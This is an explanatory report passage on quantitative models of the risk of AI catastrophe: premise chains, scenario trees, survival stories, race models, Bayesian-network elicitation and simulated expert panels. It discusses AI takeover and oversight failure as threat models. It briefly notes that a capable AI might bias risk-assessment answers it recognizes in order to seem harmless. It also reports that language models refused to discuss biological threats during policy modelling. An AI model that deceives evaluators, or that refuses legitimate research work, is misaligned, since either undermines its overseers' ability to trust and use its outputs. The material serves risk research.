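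Crux analysis compares two people's trees by replacing one of A's values with B's and measuring how far A's total moves towards B's. In Herrington and colleagues' example, A puts the risk from several AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting A's would lower B's by 2.4, so A must give the branch a probability of about 44% and B about 48%. Agreeing on one value can also move the totals further apart, if the person who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic about that value.

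Building the tree led its makers to notice their assumption that a dangerous AI would be dangerous on purpose. They came to think it considerably more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned system would make a terrible mistake. Splitting the scenarios differently draws attention to other risks. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes an estimate that divides catastrophes by type. In that estimate, an existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control of AGI as if they lose it.

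### What the map leaves out

Readers objected that the map omits the questions that matter most to them. One wanted to know how fast takeoff would be, whether extensions of current alignment techniques would work, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. Another said the two splits about what the AI knows seemed irrelevant to forecasting, and that the chance of a strong treaty and the difficulty of alignment would change the estimate more.

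The reply to these readers was that some parts of a shared structure will always be essential to some people and meaningless to others. Herrington and colleagues wanted "worldview independence", a framework that everyone could accept whatever they believed about AI. This aim explains their choice of splits, but it also limits how useful the splits are for estimation. A split is useful for estimation if the risk is very different on its two sides, and people who disagree about AI are likely to disagree about which splits meet that condition.

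Even the first split is not entirely neutral. It divides scenarios by whether AI raises or lowers the danger on balance, which the group found hard to define precisely. If AI prevents pandemics but adds a smaller risk of takeover, for example, the scenario counts as one where AI does not make things worse, even though an AI might still destroy that world.

One participant gave up on the shared tree because so many of its nodes depended on definitions, such as what counts as a goal. The participant's own tool returns to a premise chain, multiplying the answers to three questions: whether dangerous conditions can change, whether AI can change them, and whether they worsen faster than people can correct them.

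Even when the branches are exclusive, the total can be wrong if the risks entered for them are wrong. In the accident example, suppose a forecaster splits the future only by whether an accident happens. The correct risks are 17.8% with an accident and 10.6% without, which again give 13.5% in total. An accident reduces the risk whether alignment is hard or easy, but it is also evidence that alignment is hard, so the risk is higher in the accident branch. A forecaster who remembers that accidents make people careful, but forgets that they are evidence about alignment, would enter 10.6% with an accident and 19.2% without, for a total of 15.8%.

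The dependence is now in the risk at each leaf, where the forecaster still has to handle it mentally, as with the premises of a chain. The project describes its branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, but branches with nonzero probability cannot be both, because if one is true, the others are false.

Leaving out a common cause also affects the map's other tools. If A came to believe that alignment is harder, they would probably raise the risks at several leaves together. Crux analysis would show this as several small disagreements instead of one large one. The map also lets users enter a range for each value, and its makers recommend sampling from each range independently. As in the bow-tie model, this makes the range for the total too narrow if the errors are positively correlated.

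### Soares's reversal

A scenario tree treats catastrophe and survival alike, since each leaf has some chance of both. A premise chain makes one of them the default. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, and survival is assumed if any premise fails.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects that this choice largely determines the answer. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise about 50%. Six such premises make 1.6% and three make 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith had also phrased the argument positively, asking what would have to go right, but survival still needed only one of those things. Soares therefore proposes a list on which survival needs all of them:

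- at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- a fairly easy alignment problem (75%);
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent (60%).

The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares chose these figures to show what a cautious person might say, not as his own estimates. His own answers to Carlsmith's three-premise version (85%, 95% and 95%) happen to give almost the same chance of catastrophe, 77%.

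Carlsmith replied that the argument depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or an undistinguished research community might solve the problem if it is easy. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 20% chance otherwise, its probability rises from 22.5% to 38%. Carlsmith also thinks that some claims really are conjunctions, so the skill lies in working out how many separate conditions an argument requires. For example, multiplying is the right way to estimate the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery.

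Soares later published a longer list of more than a dozen things that must go right. For example, the world must allow AI developers enough time, researchers must solve the technical problems before they become lethal, and the organizations involved must recognize a real solution. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%. A reader complained that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is a separate premise and might be false.

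The conditions on such a list are plainly correlated, as Soares accepts. A civilization that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose that survival needs ten things, each with a marginal probability of 50%. Multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of survival. But suppose that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that each thing goes right with probability 95% in the first case and 5% in the second. The marginal probabilities are still 50%, but the chance of survival is now:

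0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.05¹⁰ = 0.30

Soares correctly concludes from this that a longer list cannot lower the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is pessimistic because he judges that chance to be small, and he cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence.

The reversed chain thus has the same weakness as the original, but ignoring positive correlation now makes catastrophe look too likely instead of too unlikely. Carlsmith adds that the correlation may lie in the evidence rather than in the world. For example, the difficulty of alignment probably does not affect how soon advanced AI arrives, but someone who learns that Yudkowsky was right about one should think him more likely to be right about the other.

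### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but structures its argument differently. It describes four ways humanity might avoid destruction over the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. If neither happens, alignment might give AI systems goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or oversight might let people detect and disable systems whose goals do.

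Any one of these stories is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chain rule then gives the probability of destruction. The table shows the success rates that the paper has several imaginary forecasters assign to the stories. Each rate is conditional on the failure of the earlier stories.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
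|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because they think the objections to each story make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither plateau happens, to bring the total risk down to 5%. This calculation is a fair test of what an optimist must believe, but it doesn't establish whether those probabilities are correct.

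In the survival-story argument, catastrophe happens only if every survival story fails. Carlsmith's argument also makes catastrophe depend on several things all happening, whereas Soares's list makes survival depend on that. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is the product of four 50% answers, and a fifth survival story at 50% would halve it.

As in any chain, the hard part is conditioning each probability on the earlier outcomes. If alignment has failed, powerful systems may work against their overseers, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that some of the same problems threaten both alignment and oversight. If this lowers oversight's chance of success from 50% to 30%, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 8.75%.

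In one of their own examples, the stories interfere with each other because better oversight makes a ban less likely. In 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. For the moderate optimist, cutting oversight's failure rate from 50% to 40% would increase the total risk if it also raised the chance of having no ban from 50% to more than 62.5%.

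In a published reply, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) argues that the four stories may not be exhaustive. For example, many misaligned superhuman systems might keep one another in check, so that none could take over. People would then survive without a plateau, alignment or oversight in the usual sense. Adding a story called "everything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

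Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk because they omit some ways to survive, just as chains like Carlsmith's give a lower bound. Using both would give a range for the risk, and a lower bound above the upper one would reveal a mistake. This is sensible, but the results are bounds only if the numbers in each chain are right. The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5.1% cannot be paired this way, because the first covers thousands of years and the second ends in 2070.

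In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add a fifth story about many competing AIs, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Unlisted reasons hardly matter for the party because everyone has seen many people miss parties, but nobody has comparable experience of civilizations surviving superintelligent AI.

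Another reply, Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, keeps the chain's structure but disputes one input, the probability that alignment succeeds. Nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power without destroying humanity, so Svarc thinks similar facts about AI would not show that alignment will fail. Raising alignment's chance of success from 50% to 80% would lower the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to 2.5%.

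### Froolow's race

None of these chains says in what order things happen. Froolow, who has taught modelling in health economics, thinks this matters and entered a model of it in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. In it, three outcomes race to come first:

- AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe;
- researchers solve alignment;
- something else ruins the future, such as a nuclear war, a permanent totalitarian government or people's deliberate misuse of AI.

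The outcome depends on which event happens first. A war that destroys civilization in 2045 leaves nothing for an AI to destroy in 2055, and a solution to alignment in 2045 would remove the danger from AI.

The inputs come mainly from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. To model the path to an AI catastrophe, Froolow kept Carlsmith's steps and added a time for each. The model assumes that advanced AI arrives by 2070. It is run thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the survey answers but keeping each step's probability fixed at its average. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 9.8% when the model ignored competing outcomes and 6.7% when it allowed them to happen first. A competing outcome therefore came first in nearly a third of the cases that would otherwise have ended in that catastrophe. Some of those cases ended in a different disaster, so humanity's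 total risk fell by less.

The fall results from several assumptions, most importantly that alignment is a single event that permanently reduces the risk to zero. Froolow acknowledges that alignment may come in stages, and that money or expertise may limit it more than time does.

The outcome also depends on how widely the dates vary. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median for alignment was 2060. If both happened on their median dates, alignment would come a few years too late. Alignment comes first in some scenarios only because the dates vary. Only about a fifth of respondents put alignment clearly before catastrophe.

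Some of the fall could therefore come from how the program combines the dates. Suppose that one respondent expects catastrophe in 2050 and alignment in 2060, and another expects them in 2070 and 2080. Both think that catastrophe would come first. But if the program draws the two dates separately, a quarter of its draws will put alignment in 2060, before catastrophe in 2070. This is the same error of ignoring correlation, but between dates instead of premises.

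The model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice. Froolow intends the steps towards catastrophe to cover only the case where alignment is trivially easy, and the race to cover the case where it is hard but possible. Respondents may not have made this distinction. Anyone who gave a low probability of catastrophe because researchers would probably solve alignment in time had already accounted for the race. Carlsmith's premises can account for it too, since a chain with correct conditional probabilities allows for everything that might happen before 2070. The drop to 6.7% corrects a mistake only to the extent that people overlooked timing when they chose their numbers.

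The race is more useful for studying delay, which a chain without dates cannot represent. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in the model, because alignment researchers have longer to work. Froolow estimates that each year of delay cuts the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, but doubts the model is good enough to support such a figure. The reduction would be smaller if researchers can make little progress until they have advanced systems to study.

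### Stories without probabilities

Some scenarios contain no probabilities. *AI 2027*, which a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2025, tells the story of a fictional company whose AI agents help to build ever more capable successors. It has two endings, and in one of them AI has replaced humanity by 2035. In a scenario tree, this would be a single path that forks near the end. As *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* notes, the team does not claim that the scenario is the most likely future.

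A story has to explain how each event leads to the next, so readers can object to a particular step. A bare probability for "AI improves rapidly" would give them less to object to. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the scenario hardly explains how one agent improves on the last. The second agent learns from AI-generated data, which Marcus says works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy.

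Several stories together can also show that a policy helps in one future and does harm in another, as in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting access to the most capable models might prevent misuse, but it could make matters worse if the main danger is that a few people gain too much power. A single estimate of total risk would hide this conflict.

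A good story also encourages the conjunction fallacy. Marcus refers to an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a higher chance to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe.

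Marcus tries to correct for this by multiplying. He supposes that *AI 2027* needs eight unlikely events, each with a 5% chance and independent of the others. The probability of all eight is then about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that the chance of the scenario's dark ending within a decade is practically zero. He assumes independence for simplicity, but his result depends mostly on that assumption. If there were instead a 10% chance of extremely fast AI progress, in which case each event independently had a 50% chance, and otherwise none could happen, each event would still have a 5% chance overall. But the probability of all eight would be 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.04%, which is ten million times higher.

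Even if the 0.04% figure is right, it is the probability of this particular story, not of catastrophe, which could happen in many other ways. Some of the eight steps might also come late without stopping the rest, and Marcus acknowledges that a missed step would push the timeline back.

Soares argued that if the first stages of a predicted sequence come true, the reasoning behind the whole sequence was probably sound, so the later stages deserve more confidence. This applies to stages that share a cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, although the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario. That success is good evidence about the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will turn against people.

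## What it takes to get the numbers from experts

Fault trees, Bayesian networks and scenario trees all calculate probabilities from other probabilities, so somebody has to supply the initial ones. For AI catastrophe, most of these are people's judgements, and the more a model represents, the more judgements it needs. Carlsmith's premise chain uses six, while Pilditch's network uses 73 to address much the same question.

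### How the tables grow

A true-or-false variable with k true-or-false parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each row of its conditional probability table. The probabilities for the 11 variables in Pilditch's network add up as follows.

| Parents | Variables | Rows for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hardware, design, opacity, blindness, susceptibility | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Misalignment, escape, power | 4 | 12 |
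| 3 | Construction | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Incentive | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | Catastrophe | 32 | 32 |

An unrestricted joint distribution over the same variables would need 2¹¹ − 1, or 2,047 probabilities, so the missing arrows save a great deal of work. Logic saves more. Pilditch sets 44 of the 73 entries at 0% or 100%, and eight of the remaining 29 are the same 80%. That leaves 22 numbers to think about. (Some of the zeros are judgements too. A zero for catastrophe without a misaligned goal excludes people who misuse an obedient system.)

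Collecting such numbers properly is slow. The standard procedure is the Delphi method, in which each expert independently gives estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts years to complete.

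Suitable experts on AI risk are scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The paper's models needed thousands of estimates.

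### Shortcuts for large tables

Modellers have several ways to fill a large table from a few answers. Each works by assuming something about how the parents combine.

The noisy-OR rule suits an effect that any of several causes can produce. For each cause, the expert estimates the probability that it would produce the effect if it were the only one present. The causes that are present then combine like independent events at an OR gate:

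P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An example in Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, fits this rule. Traffic alone delays a journey 90% of the time, and rain alone delays it 60%. With both, the probability of a delay is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%, so nobody has to estimate it. Modellers usually add a "leak", an extra cause that is always present and stands for everything the model omits. With ten causes and a leak, experts have to estimate 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

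Noisy-OR assumes that causes neither reinforce nor weaken one another, which is not true of Pilditch's incentive variable. When builders can see what they are getting, they want a harmless AGI with probability 80%. Misalignment, the ability to escape control, and the power to cause a catastrophe each lower this to 70% on their own. Noisy-OR would model the builders' refusal with a 20% leak, which is the chance that they refuse a harmless AGI, and a 12.5% chance that each danger puts them off. With all three dangers present, the builders would still want the system with probability 0.8 × 0.875³, or 54%. Pilditch's figure is 1%, because in his table misalignment matters far more when the AGI can also escape. Using noisy-OR would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe by 2070 from 1.6% to 2.5%.

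Interpolation starts from anchor cases. In a simple version, the expert gives the probability for the best and worst combinations of parent states, plus a weight for each parent. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous flaw with internal testing, an outside audit and a channel for staff reports, and a 10% chance with none of them. The weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, in that order. Testing and staff reports without an audit then cover 70% of the distance between the anchors, so the probability is 10% + 0.7 × 80%, or 66%.

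The rule assumes that each parent contributes the same amount whatever the states of the others. This is no more realistic for Pilditch's incentive variable than noisy-OR was, and it would make many of the middle rows wrong. But his estimate of catastrophe would stay at 1.6%, because the 1% row that matters most is the worst case, which the expert estimates directly. An expert with little time should therefore estimate the rows that most affect the result and use the rule to fill in the others.

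Ranked nodes are for variables with ordered levels, such as very low, low, medium, high and very high. A variable with three such parents has 125 rows, and each row needs four probabilities (the fifth follows from the others), so the full table takes 500 numbers. The shortcut needs only a weight for each parent and a measure of spread:

1. Put the five levels on a scale from 0 to 1, so that low is centred on 0.3, medium on 0.5 and high on 0.7.
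2. Take the weighted average of the parents' positions.
3. Centre a bell curve on that average and read off how much of it falls within each level.

For instance, suppose that a laboratory's safety depends on its security and its oversight, with security given twice the weight. If security is low and oversight is high, the average is (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.43. With a standard deviation of 0.1, safety is medium with probability 58%, low with 36% and high with 5%. This assumes that the levels are evenly spaced and that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. If weakness in either area is enough to make the laboratory unsafe, the modeller should replace the average with something closer to the minimum.

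Copulas deal with correlation directly. The expert gives each claim's marginal probability and a correlation for each pair of claims, and the copula combines these into a joint distribution. The common Gaussian version gives each claim a hidden score drawn from a bell curve. A claim counts as true when its score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match the claim's marginal probability. The scores are correlated, so the claims are too. Three premises at 50% each have a joint probability of 12.5% if they are independent and 25% if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of about 0.84 reproduces the 36.5% in this report's first hidden-factor example.

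Few experts have an intuition for the difference between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.84, although here it changes the result by more than 11 percentage points. The correlations they give must also be consistent with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Using a Gaussian copula also means assuming that the most extreme values of different variables rarely coincide, which is a bad assumption if one cause can make everything go wrong at once.

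The number of pairwise correlations also grows quickly, from ten for five parameters to 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume independence, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. They see this as a reason to keep models small, since the correlations may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a common cause. If one variable for general AI ability accounts for all the correlation among ten others, ten links replace the 45 pairs.

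### Tests of decomposition and of networks

Smaller questions are easier to answer, but errors in the answers can compound. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong examined this trade-off in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) by comparing people's direct estimates of quantities with known values to estimates built by multiplying components. In 15 problems from two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy on the nine where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. Their own experiments, with 280 people, showed the same pattern, and decomposition often made estimates of the more ordinary quantities worse.

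People are unsure about AI catastrophe, which is a reason to break the question up. But these problems were about quantities, where a person can estimate one component without supposing that another has taken a surprising value. They therefore did not test the conditioning that makes premise chains difficult.

The best experiments on networks involve BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), a web platform on which small groups without special training build a Bayesian network together. The research agency of the US intelligence services funded the platform. Each member first chooses variables, draws arrows and fills in tables alone, and sees the others' attempts only after submitting. A facilitator then assembles a group version (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020, *BARD*). Members normally use pseudonyms, to reduce the influence of opinionated members. The full training takes about four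 hours.

One of the training problems concerns Sam, a swimmer who fails a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test has a 2% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. After one positive sample, the probability that Sam cheated is 32%, and after a second it is 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms a prescription for a medicine that can trigger positive results, and the probability falls to 49%. People find this last step hard to do in their heads because the medicine could account for both positive results.

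Cruz and colleagues tested a version of BARD for individuals. They gave three problems of this kind to 59 people, of whom 29 built networks and 30 wrote their answers in blank documents after general training in probabilistic reasoning. The BARD users earned 48% of the available marks and the others 32%. On the questions that the problems explicitly asked, the scores were 48% and 20%. Expressed as Glass's delta, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the comparison group, the effects were 0.85 and 1.62. Both are large. However, the BARD users also had 3.5 hours to train instead of 1.5, and they still lost more than half the marks. (Pilditch was one of the researchers.)

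The group version did even better in *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), which randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with ordinary office software and, if they wished, the best pen-and-paper methods. Over five weeks and three problems, the teams' reports beat the individuals' by a Glass's delta of 1.4 to 2.2.

That comparison does not separate the benefit of networks from the benefit of having colleagues. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the resources for a third condition, in which groups worked without BARD. Dropout was also high, with 23 of the 44 people who started in the comparison group finishing, compared with 145 of 198 in the teams. Still, Cruz and colleagues found a benefit without any teamwork, and another experiment that Korb and colleagues cite found that even minimal Delphi-style exchanges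 improved the structure of people's networks.

A more important limit for AI risk is that the trial problems supplied the probabilities. Korb and colleagues did this deliberately, so that there would be a correct answer to mark against, and they compare a network to a calculator, which combines whatever numbers the user enters. The trials are therefore good evidence that networks prevent mistakes in combining probabilities, such as failing to condition, but they did not test whether networks help people come up with better probabilities.

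### Conditional trees

A less demanding approach is to find out which variables matter before asking for all the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a simplified Bayesian network that an expert can learn to use in about ten minutes.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. Each interviewee then named events that would change that probability, usually a series of increasingly alarming ones in 2030, 2050 and 2070, and estimated the risk of extinction if each occurred. Every event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given that the previous event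 had happened. Anyone who inspired one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. A writing team then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for a forecasting contest.

To score the questions, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would put the extinction risk at if it did or did not happen. The score, called value of information, measures how much a forecaster expects to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts extinction at 5%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 13% if it happened and lower it to 3% if it did not. The expected change is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. A more shocking event might raise the risk to 55%, but if it has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected change is about 0.1 points. The researchers report a related measure, the share of a forecaster's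 uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table gives the top three from each source.

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes or freedom of movement? | Interviews | 3.55% |
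| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does work on "superalignment" succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Does a computer pass the Turing test set for a long-running bet? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Has anyone emulated a brain? | Platforms | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters this difference was not statistically significant.

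The platform questions were a weak comparison because the researchers had picked them for popularity, and people often forecast questions that interest them rather than ones that bear on extinction. The eight judges also had no more than a minute for each question, and even the best question removed only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues say the procedure took too much labour for most purposes and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

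The results can still help someone building a network decide which variables to include, though the choice may depend on whose network it is. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts, most of whom put extinction above 10%, also cared about whether alignment had succeeded. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to compare such people, in which one person adopts the other's breakdown of the problem and fills in their own probabilities.

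In August 2024, Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the best indicators in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to public forecasting. Some of the events have 2030 deadlines, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

### Extracting networks from texts

Many people have already written down their views on AI risk, and a language model can read them faster than an interviewer can collect them. In 2025 Valentin Meyer built *AMTAIR*, a system that turns written arguments into Bayesian networks, as part of the thesis on MTAIR mentioned earlier. A language model first lists the claims in a text and which of them influence which. A person can correct this structure before the program generates a question for every row of every table. The language model then answers the questions from the text, converting words such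 as "likely" into numbers where the text gives none.

*AMTAIR* produced a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report in minutes. Meyer estimates that an expert might need days to do this by hand. Meyer also had two people independently extract a network from a paper on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. Each person needed four to six hours, while the program took less than two minutes. The two people drew nearly the same structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, since a phrase like "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%.

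This shows that the system is fast and that part of the disagreement is in the texts themselves, but it provides little evidence about the system's accuracy. Meyer reports that the system's output broadly matched people's readings but leaves a systematic comparison to future work. Much of the chapter on validation describes what that comparison would probably find.

The method for filling gaps is also risky. Where the text gives no probability, *AMTAIR* assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a true-or-false variable. Authors seldom mention combinations they consider harmless, so this default can overstate the risk, though Meyer calls it conservative. If Pilditch had left the 30 zeros in his final table unstated, replacing each with 50% would have raised the probability of catastrophe by 2070 from 1.6% to about 50%.

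A later system tries to build one network from many separate chains. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, applied it to a policy report on defending the United States against biological threats. It has three steps:

1. A language model extracts short causal chains, each leading from a source of risk to a harm.
2. The program looks for events in different chains that have similar descriptions. One call to a language model proposes a merged label, and a second scores the merger from 0 to 10. The program accepts a score of 8 or more, unless the merger would create a loop.
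3. A language model estimates a range for each event's probability and for the cost of each harm.

The second step determines how the network represents dependence. If the program fails to merge two descriptions of the same event, it treats one common cause as two separate events, and if it merges two different events, it adds a common cause that does not exist. In a test, the program missed 26% of the 50 pairs that belonged together and wrongly accepted 16% of the 50 that did not.

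In the third step, experts avoid large tables by giving a single probability that applies whenever any of an event's parents is active. This is cruder than noisy-OR, because five active causes make the event no more likely than one. In the delayed-journey example, a single number would replace 90%, 60% and 96%.

Marx built the system over a weekend at a hackathon, with AI writing nearly all the code, and advises against basing decisions on its estimates. It is meant to rank events by how much policy choices would improve with better information about them, so that human experts know where to spend their time. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the ranking depends on the language model's own estimates. Marx also notes that the language models repeatedly refused to discuss biological threats, so the network may omit some of the most serious ones.

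### Language models in place of experts

Language models could also give the estimates in place of experts. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with a panel of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all simulated by the same language model. Each specialist gave an estimate with reasons, another instance of the model summarized the arguments, and the specialists then revised their estimates.

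They first tested such panels, without the revision round, on questions with known answers. They showed each panel how various AI agents had performed on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked it to predict another agent's success rate. On three sets of tasks, the correlation between predictions and results was between 0.91 and 0.98 for panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 from always guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, most of this accuracy disappeared. The panels evidently relied on prior information about particular AI systems, so the test involved comparing a familiar system with similar ones, which is much easier than estimating the chance of something unprecedented.

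Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts:

- In a study of how much AI helps people create malware, two human panels had differed from each other by 17 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5, and the Claude panel by 13.
- In the ransomware part of the cybercrime study described above, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities, but less so for open-ended counts such as the number of attackers.
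- In a study of melting ice sheets, both panels' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human one. For 2300 the two panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement was therefore highest near known baselines and lowest for distant, unfamiliar outcomes, the kind that most questions about AI catastrophe involve. It is unclear who was right in those cases, because the human experts' estimates can't be checked against known answers either.

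Studies with simulated experts are easy to repeat, which can help researchers find badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts put the average ransom far too low. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. Human experts can misread a conditional question in the same way, but a facilitator can't easily call them back to check.

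Five simulated specialists are much less informative than five experts, however. In the ransomware study, estimates from different specialists simulated by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion. Estimates from the same specialist simulated by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after discussion. So a narrow range from one model's panel mostly reflects the shared model. In the tests with known answers, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

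Jackson and colleagues describe a more basic objection, that the method is circular because it uses AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems built in the same way. One part of the problem is that language models learn from published texts, so a model's estimate of existential risk may largely repeat Carlsmith's figure and others like it. Consulting models from several companies helps only a little if they were all trained on the same reports.

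The other part of the objection is that a capable system might recognize a risk assessment and bias its answers. Tests on questions with known answers could miss this, because a system trying to seem harmless could answer all of those correctly and bias only the answers that nobody can check. The objection is fairly weak for questions with outside data, such as how often phishing emails succeed, but much stronger for loss of control.

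Jackson and colleagues would not give up on simulated experts, since real ones are scarce, but they want people to supervise them. They add that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimates even when they are as good as a human's. In the cybercrime study, one security expert checked all the simulated estimates of how much AI would help attackers for implausible values. A reviewer can catch a wildly wrong number this way, but would probably miss a small, consistent bias. If each of ten conditional probabilities in a chain is a tenth too low, each may look reasonable, but their product is 65% too low.

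## Networks with elicited numbers for AI misuse

The most fully quantified networks of AI risk model cybercrime rather than loss of control, which has not yet happened in the sense that worries Carlsmith. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and security companies and government agencies collect figures on these attacks, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers have also built many tests of how well AI systems perform hacking tasks. A modeller can therefore estimate the damage done without AI and then how much AI adds.

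The records still have large gaps. Criminals seldom reveal their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Data on how often each step of an attack succeeds are especially scarce, so these networks also depend on expert judgement.

### From test scores to yearly damage

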